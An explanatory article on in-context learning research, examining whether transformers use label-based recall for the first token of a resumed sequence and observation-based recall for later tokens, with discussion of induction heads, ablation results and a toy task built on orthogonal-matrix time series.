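# Do transformers use different mechanisms for the first and later tokens of an in-context task?

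## In-context learning, induction heads and the question of the first token

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a model might have to continue the prompt "X: El perro duerme. Y: The dog is sleeping. X: Tengo dos hermanas. Y: I have two sisters. X: Mañana lloverá en Lima. Y:". The prompt doesn't mention Spanish, English or translation, and "X:" and "Y:" are arbitrary labels. Only the two finished pairs show that the text after "Y:" translates the preceding sentence into English. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, used prompts of this form to study how a transformer (the neural-network design behind most current language models) begins such an answer and how it continues. They conjecture that it uses different mechanisms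 to begin and to continue.

Suppose the correct answer is "Tomorrow it will rain in Lima". Before the first word, the model has the two example pairs, the new Spanish sentence and the label. If it doesn't use the label, many continuations are possible, such as another Spanish sentence, a reply or a remark about the weather. One word later, the prompt also contains "Tomorrow", an English word that translates the first word of the Spanish sentence. The label is now one word back and still identifies the task, but the model no longer needs it, because even a model that had ignored the label could guess from "Tomorrow" that this is a translation and that "it" comes next.

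A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, it picks one, adds it to the prompt and repeats. Researchers who want a score for each position usually use teacher forcing instead. They put the correct answer into the prompt and measure how well the model predicts each of its tokens from the correct ones before it. Daniels and colleagues do this in their toy task, in which a small transformer continues labelled sequences of vectors. They append the true values after the label, so the model has the correct first value in its context when it predicts the second.

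A model might get the first token right on 20 prompts out of 100 and, when given the correct first token, get the second right on 90. Generating both tokens itself, it would get both right on at most 20. The score of 90 measures how well the model continues a translation when it is given the correct start. Training also supplies the correct prefix, so a model gets useful practice at second tokens long before it can produce a first one, and the two abilities can develop in either order.

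### How an induction head copies

Inside a transformer, every token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it using attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

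For a position *i*, a head computes a weight for each position *j* up to and including *i*, by comparing a "query" vector at *i* with a "key" vector at *j*. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, write the head's output as a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_{j} a_{i,j}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a "value" vector computed from the residual stream at *j*. So the weights determine which positions *i* gets information from, and the value vectors contain that information.

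The best-studied case is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define by its behaviour on the pattern [A][B]…[A]: token A appeared earlier with B after it, A has now appeared again, and the head raises the probability of B. Say a novel contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. (Treat each word as one token.) The copying takes two heads in different layers:

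1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* makes each position attend to the position just before it. At "Dursley" this head adds to the residual stream a trace of "Mrs", in effect a note that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "Mrs" that matches keys with that note in them. The match is at "Dursley", so most of the attention goes there.
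3. The value vector at "Dursley" encodes the token itself. The head adds it to the residual stream at the second "Mrs", and "Dursley" becomes a more probable next token.

A transformer with one layer can't do this. A head computes its attention weights from the information at the two positions it compares, and the token before "Dursley" isn't represented at the position of "Dursley" until an earlier head copies it there. Olsson and colleagues tested this by letting each head blend the key at every position with the key from the position before, which replaces the previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked.

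In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found the same steps in a minimal two-layer model trained to look up an item's label. Of the 19 quantities that describe the model's training, three grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When the researchers removed the other 16, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner.

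At the final "Y:" in the translation prompt, a strictly literal induction head finds the two earlier occurrences of "Y:" and promotes what followed them, "The" and "I", which are both wrong. The model needs to retrieve something like the task there, and one later line of work looks for it in *task vectors*, internal activations that carry a demonstrated task from the examples to the answer.

Matching can also be looser than this. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that meets their definition of an induction head on random tokens and also helps translate between English, French and German. It attends to the word in the earlier language whose meaning should come next. At "Tomorrow", a head like that could match "Mañana", attend to "lloverá" and push the model towards the English for "it will rain", without using the label. This is a sketch of what could happen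 in the opening prompt, and Olsson and colleagues call their own examples anecdotal.

### Do models rely on these heads?

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Here, a "later token" is one far along in a long document, not the second token of an answer. In models with more than one layer, this gain grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is the unit of prediction loss under natural logarithms). Induction heads formed during the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During this period, one model also got better at predicting phrases that recur in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two cases of "Mrs Dursley", as a model that had just acquired the copying rule would.

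Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so they also ran trained models with individual heads removed, a procedure called ablation. In small models with attention heads and no MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence. For small models with MLPs, they regard the ablations as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the *main* mechanism. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the evidence was mostly correlational.

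Later work partly fills this gap, for models of up to about nine billion parameters. Saanum and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models random tokens arranged in repeating, nested patterns, then removed every induction head. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues gave larger models 500 shuffled words followed by a repeat of one from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had originally come next. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, that probability fell from about 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with a hundred removed, whereas removing random heads mostly raised it. Llama-3.1-8B barely favoured the next word even with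 its heads intact, so there was little effect to remove. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training weakens in-context learning and that promoting it strengthens in-context learning.

So induction heads do real work, above all where the task is to repeat something in order. It doesn't follow that a head matters because it *looks* like an induction head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained some models on natural text alone and others on natural text with copying drills mixed in, each drill being 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the drills produced induction heads in earlier layers. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and tested the models on simple tasks such as capitalising a word:

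| Model size (parameters) | Change in score, natural text only | Change in score, with copying drills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% |

The drilled models had more induction activity at the two smaller sizes but depended on it less. The exact figures are somewhat suspect, since removing *random* heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its score by 17%. The 1-billion row doesn't separate the strength of induction heads from reliance on them, because the natural-text model had both the stronger heads and the larger loss.

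Components other than induction heads also contribute to in-context learning. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the strongest induction head in small open models with the MLP in the same layer, and finds that removing the MLP damages in-context copying at least as much as removing the head (2.16 against 1.41 on the copying score for Pythia-70m). *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a representation of the demonstrated task. In all three of its 3-billion-parameter models, removing function-vector heads did more harm to performance on tasks given by a few examples, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the gain between the 50th and the 500th token. These two measurements of in-context learning therefore depend on partly different heads.

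Neither measurement isolates the first token of an answer. The 50-to-500 gain averages over tokens in ordinary documents, regardless of their role, and a score for a whole answer combines its first token with the rest.

### What "different mechanisms" could mean

Daniels and colleagues conjecture that when a transformer has read examples of a task in its prompt, and then a label that calls for the task again, it predicts the first token after the label by one mechanism and the later tokens of the same answer by another. For the first token they propose *label-based recall*, in which the model uses the label to find the earlier sequence or task and continues it. For the later tokens they propose *observation-based recall*, in which the model identifies the earlier sequence from the most recent values and makes little use of the label.

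"Mechanism" can stand for three separate claims here, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

One claim is that the first and later predictions use different information. The first depends on the label, and later ones depend on the tokens that have come since. Researchers can test this by swapping in a wrong label and checking which predictions change. But a single set of heads could produce the expected result, because the same induction head can respond to different cues. At "Y:", it retrieves what followed "Y:" earlier in the context, and one token later it retrieves what followed the new token.

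Another claim is about when the model learns to make each prediction well. Researchers measure this by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In the toy task, the model makes good second predictions well before it makes good first ones. Two mechanisms that form at different times would produce such a lag, but so might a single mechanism that learns to handle easy cases before hard ones. The second prediction should be easier because the model has all the information it had for the first, plus a correct token.

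The strongest claim is that the model uses different heads, MLPs and connections for the first and later tokens. To test it, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on one task. They search once for the first token and once for the second. Daniels and colleagues found two circuits in their toy model that share no connections. This doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, because a network can contain spare copies of one computation. Sabry and Belz interpret the mild losses in their drilled models as a sign of such copies. If a search kept one copy for the first token and another for the second, the two circuits would not overlap even though they do the same thing.

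## The labelled time-series task and the order in which its abilities appear

First and later tokens are hard to compare in translation because nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would do on either. Daniels and colleagues built a toy task in which the best possible prediction is known at every position.

Its raw material is a sequence of *states*, each a vector of five numbers that serves as one token. The five numbers of the first state, $\mathbf{x}_0$, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/5. Each later state is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix:

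$$\mathbf{x}_{i+1} = U\mathbf{x}_i$$

Here $U$ is a random 5 × 5 orthogonal matrix, which rotates a vector, and perhaps reflects it, but keeps its length. So all the states in a sequence have the same squared length. This squared length averages 1 across sequences, so a model that always outputs zeros has an expected squared error of 1. This *zero predictor* is the simplest baseline. There is no noise, so $U$ and the current state determine the next state exactly.

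A choice of $U$ is called a *system*. It corresponds to the task in a language prompt, such as translating from Spanish. The model has to infer the system from the states in its context.

### Building a training example

Daniels and colleagues first generate a library of 40,000 systems, each with one initial state, and continue each sequence for 251 states. A training example, or *trace*, also has 251 positions. They fill it like this:

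1. Put a start symbol in the first position. Draw a number $N$ between 1 and 25 from a Zipf distribution with exponent 1.5, which favours small numbers (about 45% of traces get $N = 1$).
2. Pick $N$ systems at random from the library. Give each a random pair of labels, one to open a segment and one to close it.
3. Draw a number of cuts from a Poisson distribution with mean $2N$ and place them at random in the trace, which divides it into segments.
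4. For each segment, pick one of the $N$ systems at random. Write its open label, then its states, then its close label. A system that appears for the first time starts at $\mathbf{x}_0$. A system that has appeared before continues from where it stopped.

(If two cuts coincide, they ignore one. Cuts only one or two positions apart leave room for labels and no states.)

With brackets as labels and $\mathbf{y}$ for the states of a second system, a trace might begin like this:

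$$(\;\mathbf{x}_0\;\;\mathbf{x}_1\;\;\mathbf{x}_2\;)\;\;\{\;\mathbf{y}_0\;\;\mathbf{y}_1\;\}\;\;(\;\mathbf{x}_3\;\;\mathbf{x}_4\;\ldots$$

At the second round bracket the model should output $\mathbf{x}_3$. This is the first token after the label, and $\mathbf{x}_4$ is the second.

The label pairs are redrawn for every trace, so the round bracket may go with one matrix in this trace and a different one in the next. The model has to infer what a bracket means from the context, because it can't learn that from training, just as it couldn't learn that "Y:" means English.

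The input at each position is 57 numbers: 50 that identify a label (25 pairs), one for the start symbol, one that flags a state, and five for the state's values. The main model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 2.42 million parameters, 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. It outputs five numbers as its prediction of the next state, whereas a language model would output probabilities. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction and ignores positions where the next item is a label, so the model never has to predict when a segment will end.

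The training settings are ordinary: AdamW with a learning rate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, weight decay of 0.01 and batches of 512 traces. One run takes around five days on a single GPU. Every trace is a new interleaving of sequences from the same library of 40,000. After 62.5 million traces, the model has trained on each sequence more than 1,500 times on average, so it has plenty of opportunity to overfit.

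### How many states reveal the matrix

Two consecutive states are one worked example of what $U$ does, with $\mathbf{x}_0$ as the input and $\mathbf{x}_1$ as the output, say. A matrix acting on five-dimensional vectors is fully determined once you know its outputs for five linearly independent inputs. Five such pairs take six states:

$$U = [\mathbf{x}_1\;\mathbf{x}_2\;\mathbf{x}_3\;\mathbf{x}_4\;\mathbf{x}_5]\,[\mathbf{x}_0\;\mathbf{x}_1\;\mathbf{x}_2\;\mathbf{x}_3\;\mathbf{x}_4]^{-1}$$

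From the seventh state on, then, perfect prediction is possible. For shorter sequences, Daniels and colleagues compare the model with a *pseudoinverse predictor*, which estimates the matrix from whatever pairs it has and applies the estimate to the latest state:

$$\widehat{\mathbf{x}}_{i+1} = \widehat{U}\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \widehat{U} = [\mathbf{x}_1 \ldots \mathbf{x}_i]\,[\mathbf{x}_0 \ldots \mathbf{x}_{i-1}]^{\dagger}$$

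The dagger stands for the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when the matrix isn't square. In effect, the predictor splits $\mathbf{x}_i$ into two parts. One part is a combination of earlier inputs, so the earlier pairs determine where $U$ sends it. The other part is perpendicular to all the earlier inputs, and the predictor uses zero as its estimate of where $U$ sends that part. No other estimate does better on average, because a random orthogonal matrix is as likely to send that part in any remaining direction as in the opposite one.

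Each new pair removes a fifth of the expected error:

| State to predict | $\mathbf{x}_0$ | $\mathbf{x}_1$ | $\mathbf{x}_2$ | $\mathbf{x}_3$ | $\mathbf{x}_4$ | $\mathbf{x}_5$ | $\mathbf{x}_6$ onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| Lowest expected squared error | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The second column of numbers will matter later. In a new system, nobody can predict $\mathbf{x}_1$ from $\mathbf{x}_0$ any better than by outputting zeros.

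### How attention layers could estimate a matrix

Transformers have no built-in operation for inverting matrices, so it isn't obvious that they can do this. The orthogonal systems come from *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024), which splits the job into estimating the matrix (or a power of it) from the context and then using the estimate to predict the next token.

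A rough estimate takes a single step of gradient descent. Start from a matrix of zeros and adjust it once to reduce the error of predicting each state from the one before. With step size $\eta$, the resulting prediction is

$$\widehat{U}\mathbf{x}_i = \eta \sum_{t<i} (\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{x}_{t+1}$$

This has the form of an attention head's output. The weight on each earlier position measures how similar $\mathbf{x}_t$ is to the current state, and the value is the state that came next. It resembles an induction head with graded matches because it favours the states that followed earlier states similar to the current one. As in the induction head, an earlier step must bring each state and its successor together at one position.

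In *On learning linear dynamical systems in context with attention layers*, Vlǎdǎrean, Zhang and Sra (2026) study noisy systems and give the optimal weights for a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual normalisation of attention weights. They show that this layer is equivalent to one gradient-descent step on predicting each observation from the previous one. When the prediction can use a longer window of observations, they find a connection to preconditioned conjugate gradient, a faster method for solving linear equations.

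One step gives a crude estimate if the states point in some directions more than in others. The least-squares solution corrects for that, and a stack of layers can approximate the correction by repeating a small update. In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) construct such a stack for noisy systems whose states would shrink towards zero without the noise. Its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length $T$, and its error falls roughly as $\log(T)/T$, which is comparable to least squares. But they prove that for a broad class of one-layer linear transformers, the error stays above a fixed floor however long the sequence gets, even on one-dimensional systems.

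These results make it plausible that 12 layers are enough to learn a system in context. But they concern what suitable weights *could* compute, so they don't show which algorithm the trained model uses. Cole and colleagues also study noisy, shrinking systems rather than noise-free rotations. The results all deal with one unbroken sequence, which involves no recall and has no labels.

### Why copying gives the wrong answer

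Suppose a trace contains a segment with ten states, $\mathbf{x}_0$ to $\mathbf{x}_9$, between round brackets. Other segments follow, and then the opening round bracket appears again. The correct next state is $\mathbf{x}_{10}$.

A literal induction head matches the bracket with its earlier occurrence and promotes the state that followed it, $\mathbf{x}_0$. This is the start of the old segment, but the model has to predict the segment's continuation. In the translation prompt, the same rule returned the first word of an old answer. Copying $\mathbf{x}_0$ gives an expected squared error of 1.6, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Copying the last state of the old segment, $\mathbf{x}_9$, gives an expected error of 2.

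$\mathbf{x}_{10}$ hasn't appeared in the context, so the model can't copy it. The model has to find the old segment by its label, retrieve $\mathbf{x}_9$ or something equivalent, and apply a matrix inferred from the old states. Daniels and colleagues contrast this with multi-query associative recall, an older toy task in which the answer to each query is an exact copy of a token in the context.

They also trained models on an *identity* version of the task, where the state never changes:

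$$\mathbf{x}_{i+1} = \mathbf{x}_i$$

In the identity version, the right answer is whatever followed the open label last time, so an induction head would be enough. The first token is still harder to predict than the later ones. With 19 systems in the context, the trained identity model has a squared error of about 0.01 on the first token after the label and about 0.0001 or less on the later ones. The later ones are easy because the model only has to repeat the state it has just read. First-token recall emerges during training in this version too, so the difficulty of applying a matrix can't be the whole reason it comes late in the main version.

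### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Random traces are a poor test of recall because the number of systems, the length of the segments and the point at which any system resumes all vary at once. Daniels and colleagues instead test on traces with a fixed format. They generate 100 new systems, with 1,000 initial states each, and build every test trace in two parts.

The *haystack* consists of $N$ segments from $N$ different systems, with $N$ between 1 and 19. Each segment has ten states, $\mathbf{x}_0$ to $\mathbf{x}_9$, between its own pair of labels. Then one of the open labels appears again, followed by the true continuation of its segment, $\mathbf{x}_{10}$ to $\mathbf{x}_{19}$. When the model predicts $\mathbf{x}_{11}$, it has the correct $\mathbf{x}_{10}$ in its context. The resumed segment is the *needle*, which in the main results is always the first segment of the haystack. For each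 $N$, the experiments use 50 different line-ups of systems, and the reported errors are medians.

Ten states are more than the six needed to determine a system, so zero error is possible for every state after the repeated label, including the first.

Suppose a model could predict how each of the $N$ old segments would continue but could not use the label to identify which one resumes. Its best output for the first token would be the average of the $N$ candidates, with an expected squared error of $1 - 1/N$. That is 0.5 for two systems, 0.8 for five and about 0.95 for nineteen. An error well below these values means the model is using the label. With a single system in the haystack, the formula gives zero, so a model could do well without the label by always continuing the only old segment. Daniels and colleagues call this case arguably trivial.

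Predicting the second token also requires a form of recall. When the model predicts $\mathbf{x}_{11}$, the only state it has from the resumed segment is $\mathbf{x}_{10}$. In a new system, one state would not be enough to predict the next, and the error would be 1. If the model's error on $\mathbf{x}_{11}$ is far below 1, it must be getting the matrix from the old segment, whether or not it used the label to find that segment. This is presumably why the abstract of *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics*, a version of the work listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the early success on second tokens "seemingly recall-related behavior".

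### What the model learns first

The model's abilities appear at different times. The first, predicting one long, uninterrupted sequence from a new system, develops gradually. As training proceeds, the model gets steadily closer to the pseudoinverse predictor, though at early checkpoints its predictions stop improving after a certain amount of context. By 62.5 million training examples, its error closely matches the pseudoinverse predictor's on the early states, and its median squared error is about 0.0002 by the end of the 251 positions. With further training, performance on new systems gets worse because of overfitting, as expected with a fixed library, so Daniels and colleagues use the checkpoint at 62.5 million examples as their final model.

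Restarting inference for a new system is a separate skill. When the third segment of a haystack introduces a third system, the model should set aside the first two and start inferring a new matrix. Early in training it can't do this, and its errors in the third segment are well above those at the same steps of the first segment, except at the first step, which is unpredictable in both. The model begins to improve at around 2 million examples, and by about 4.1 million it restarts well in segments throughout the haystack. Some interference from earlier systems remains at the end of training. The more systems the model has already seen, the worse it predicts the sixth, seventh and eighth states of a new one. The best possible error at those states is at or near zero, so even a little interference is noticeable.

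First-token recall comes much later. The error on the first state after a repeated label stays high and flat for most of early training. With one system in the haystack, it starts to fall at about 15 million examples. With five systems, it hardly moves until closer to 25 million, by which time the one-system error has already dropped substantially. Because a model can pass the one-system test without reading the label, the five-system curve is the better guide to when label-based recall begins.

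Meanwhile, the model's predictions of the second, third, seventh and eighth states after the label improve well before the first-token error begins to drop. With two systems in the haystack, for instance, the median error on the second state is about 0.02 at 20 million examples. The error on the second and third states falls, rises for a while and then falls again, and the rise is more pronounced for larger haystacks.

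Abrupt improvements like this can be an artefact of scoring. If a model gets credit only for fully correct answers, its score can stay flat while it gradually improves, then jump. That explanation is unlikely here, because squared error gives credit for partial progress, and the same measure shows the model learning the first system gradually.

Daniels and colleagues call it surprising that the model learns to predict the second token before the first, and it would surprise a human reader, who would start from the label. The lag alone is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the second token is also easier to predict. But it does show that a model can continue a resumed sequence before it can begin one.

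Daniels and colleagues also trained smaller and larger models, from 212,000 parameters with 3 layers to 10.7 million with 24. In both the orthogonal and identity versions, first-token recall emerges after fewer examples in the larger models. They counted recall as having emerged when the mean squared error fell below 0.5 for orthogonal systems and 0.4 for identity systems, cutoffs they chose by looking at the curves. For haystacks of three or more orthogonal systems, averaging the candidates would give an error above 0.5, so passing that cutoff implies some use of the label. The difference between models may not be due to size alone, because batch size and learning rate also vary, and Daniels and colleagues haven't verified that their way of scaling the learning rate is the best one.

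### An error that stays flat and one that grows

At the final checkpoint, the model predicts the first state after the repeated label with a median squared error of about 0.015. This error barely changes as the haystack grows from one system to nineteen, even though the model has to choose among nineteen earlier systems in fewer than 1% of cases during training. With nineteen systems, averaging the candidates would give an error of about 0.95. So by this stage, the model reliably uses the label to find the right system.

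By contrast, the model's errors on the second, third, seventh and eighth states grow with the number of systems. With nineteen systems in the haystack, it predicts the second state worse than the first.

This is odd because the open label is still in the context, one position further back, and identifies the system just as well as before. To predict $\mathbf{x}_{10}$, the model had to pick out the right system and apply its matrix to $\mathbf{x}_9$. To predict $\mathbf{x}_{11}$, it could apply the same matrix to $\mathbf{x}_{10}$, which it has just been given. A model that did this should have about the same error on both predictions, regardless of how many other systems are present. The length of a large haystack can't by itself explain the difference, since both predictions follow the same haystack.

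Because the needle is always the first segment, a larger haystack also puts it farther from the repeated label. Daniels and colleagues tested other positions in haystacks of nineteen and found that the first-token prediction is better when the needle is early in the context, while the second-token prediction is slightly better when the needle is the segment closest to the end. The position used in the main test therefore favours the first-token prediction, which may help to keep its curve flat, and slightly disadvantages the second-token prediction. Averaging over all needle positions would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the number of systems.

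The model predicts best when the last segment of the haystack continues with no labels in between. It does worse when it has to recall a segment that resumes, and worse still on the opening states of a system it is seeing for the first time. The old segment therefore helps the model predict the later states, but less than the label would allow.

A model that identified the system by comparing recent states with the old segments would have this weakness, because each additional system is one more it might confuse with the right one. The growing error alone can't confirm that the model works this way, since a model that used the label poorly might also get worse with more labels to tell apart. A test with a deliberately wrong label can separate the two explanations, because the later predictions should get worse if they depend on the label at all.

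## Four tests that alter the label or the states

In an ordinary trace, the label and the states that follow it always identify the same system. After the first state, a model that relies on the label makes the same predictions as one that relies on the states, so you can't tell from the errors alone which cue it uses. To separate the cues, Daniels and colleagues ran four tests on altered needle-in-a-haystack traces. They changed the final open label, or the states around it, so that the two cues disagree or one becomes useless. They measured their main model's errors at checkpoints throughout training, but never trained it on the altered traces, which break patterns that hold in all its training data.

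### What each hypothesis predicts

Under label-based recall, the model identifies an old system by its repeated label and uses that system's matrix for the first state and every later state.

Under observation-based recall, the model ignores the label and waits for a state. Suppose the haystack contains two systems whose last states were $\mathbf{x}_9^{(1)}$ and $\mathbf{x}_9^{(2)}$, and the resumed segment has just opened with $\mathbf{x}_{10}$. The model can check which of two equations holds:

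$$\mathbf{x}_{10} = U_1\mathbf{x}_9^{(1)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbf{x}_{10} = U_2\mathbf{x}_9^{(2)}$$

There is no noise, so barring a coincidence only one of them holds, and a single state is enough to identify the system. Daniels and colleagues call this form of recall Bayesian, because the model starts with several candidates and uses the data to decide between them. If several candidates survive, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of their continuations, each weighted by its probability. (This is the *posterior mean*; *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) derives the same rule for regression tasks.)

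The model can't use observation-based recall to predict the first state, because it has no observation to check before that state arrives. The final model's low first-token error already shows that it uses the label there. The tests are more informative about the later states, where either the label or the observations would be enough.

A two-dimensional example shows how the predictions differ. System A rotates its state by 90° anticlockwise at each step, and system B by 180°. Both were at (1, 0) when their segments closed. When A's segment resumes, its next two true states are (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

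- After A's label, label-based recall turns (1, 0) by 90° and gives (0, 1), which is correct.
- If B's label replaces A's, label-based recall gives (−1, 0). The squared error is (0 + 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2.
- Once the model has seen (0, 1), only A fits, because B would have moved to (−1, 0). Observation-based recall then turns (0, 1) by 90° and correctly gives (−1, 0), whichever label came before.
- Label-based recall with B's label turns (0, 1) by 180° instead. It gives (0, −1), and the squared error is 2 again.

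Errors in the five-dimensional task vary from trace to trace, but a model that confidently predicts the wrong system's state also has an expected error of 2 there. That is twice the error of the zero predictor. Similar calculations give the expected errors of a model that follows one hypothesis perfectly, with two old systems in the haystack:

| Change to the trace | First state, label-based | First state, observation-based | Second state, label-based | Second state, observation-based |
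|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Label of another old system | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Same next state for every system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Label not seen before | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Old label before a new system | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The label-based columns assume that the model treats an unseen label as the start of a new system and outputs zeros for the first two states. The observation-based column for the first state assumes that the model averages the continuations of the two old systems, even when the real segment belongs to neither.

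Daniels and colleagues state their predictions in words, and their charts show median errors, while the table gives means. The two can differ noticeably, as with the zero predictor, which has a mean error of 1 but a median of about 0.87. So only large differences between the table and the charts are informative.

### The label of another system in the haystack

The simplest test replaces the final open label with the open label of a different haystack segment and leaves the states after it unchanged, so they still continue the needle. In the example, B's label is followed by A's states.

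When the label is changed, the first-token error rises sharply late in training, whereas it falls sharply on normal traces. This rise is expected if the model has learned to retrieve the system that the label stands for, since a confident wrong answer produces a larger error than a vague one. A model that had not learned the labels would not show the rise. Because only the label differs between the two sets of traces, this is good causal evidence that the model uses the label to recall the first token.

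The errors on the second, third, seventh and eighth states hardly change. With two systems in the haystack and 20 million training examples, the median error on the second state is about 0.02, the same as with the right label. A model that chose its matrix by the label would have an expected error of 2.

That checkpoint is a fairly easy case, though, because at 20 million examples the model is only beginning to use labels. The later checkpoints matter more. By then the model has learned what the label stands for, and swapping it ruins the first prediction, but the curves for the later states, even one token later, stay almost identical to the normal ones.

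Label-based recall therefore doesn't explain how the model predicts the later tokens, at least when the states and the label conflict. But a model could still use the label when the state doesn't identify the system. In this test, the first state identifies the needle and the swapped label contradicts it, so a model that normally combines both cues but gives more weight to the state would produce the same result. To rule that out, Daniels and colleagues needed traces in which only the label identifies the system.

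### The same next state for every system

They built such traces by generating the haystack backwards. They drew one random vector to serve as $\mathbf{x}_{10}$ for all the systems, then rewound each system from it:

$$\mathbf{x}_{i-1} = U^{T}\mathbf{x}_i$$

Because $U$ is orthogonal, its transpose $U^{T}$ undoes the rotation. The old segments have different states from $\mathbf{x}_0$ to $\mathbf{x}_9$, but all would continue to the same $\mathbf{x}_{10}$. After the final label, which is correct in this test, the trace continues with the shared $\mathbf{x}_{10}$ and then the needle's own $\mathbf{x}_{11}$.

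Only the relation between the rewound segments is unusual. Each segment is ordinary on its own, because a random starting vector has the same distribution after any rotation.

In the example, suppose the shared next state is (0, 1). System A was last at (1, 0), as before, but B must now have been last at (0, −1). When the model sees (0, 1), that state fits both systems. A would continue to (−1, 0) and B to (0, −1), and only the label shows which continuation is correct.

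If a model ignores the label here, it should hedge. Suppose *N* systems are equally likely, and write $\mathbf{v}_k = U_k\mathbf{x}_{10}$ for the continuation under system *k*. The best prediction is their average:

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_k$$

Every $\mathbf{v}_k$ has the same squared length as $\mathbf{x}_{10}$, which averages 1. Their directions are random and independent, so the dot product of any two of them averages zero. Then the expected value of $\mathbf{v}_1\cdot\mathbf{m}$ is 1/*N*, and so is the expected squared length of $\mathbf{m}$. If system 1 turns out to be the right one, the expected error is

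$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{m}\rVert^2 = 1-\frac{2}{N}+\frac{1}{N} = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For two systems this is 0.5, the same as for a first token predicted without the label. In the example, the average of (−1, 0) and (0, −1) is (−0.5, −0.5), and its squared error is 0.5 whichever system is right.

With two systems, a model that uses the label can predict the second state exactly, while a model that lacks the label and hedges optimally between the two systems has an expected error of 0.5. The trained model's median error is near 1.0, compared with about 0.01 on normal traces, and it stays almost flat throughout training. The hedging model's median error would be somewhat below 0.5, because its errors are skewed towards small values, so comparing a median with an expected error doesn't explain the gap. When the state doesn't reveal the system, the trained model neither uses the label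 nor hedges between the candidates, and its error is about what it would get by outputting zeros.

It is less clear whether the model *does* output zeros, because picking one of the two systems at random would also give an expected error of 1. Half the guesses would have an error of 0 and the other half an expected error of 2. One way to tell is to compare the model's outputs, not just its errors, with those of rival strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) does this for small transformers trained on a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random sequences where the current symbol sets the probabilities of the next. It compares each checkpoint with four ideal predictors. Two of these infer from the observed symbols which training chain produced the sequence, then use that chain's probabilities. This is close to observation-based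 recall, except that the candidates are in the model's weights instead of its context. The predictor that best matched the transformer changed during training, and the attention patterns changed with it. A similar comparison here could show whether the second prediction is close to zero, to the average or to one of the candidates.

Hedging isn't beyond transformers in general. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), a transformer trained on a mixture of two kinds of regression task matched the posterior mean for the mixture at every context length. Unfamiliar data needn't throw a model off either. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on Markov chains in which every symbol stands for a pair of independent parts, and then altered the test sequences. They first calculated how an ideal Bayesian predictor that knows only the training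 rules would respond:

- When they shuffled the symbols, so that the pairs no longer fitted the rules, the predicted excess loss was 2.237 bits per symbol in one setting. The transformer's was 2.309.
- When they changed the rules for both parts in the middle of a sequence, the predicted increase in loss was 0.345 bits and the transformer's was 0.350.

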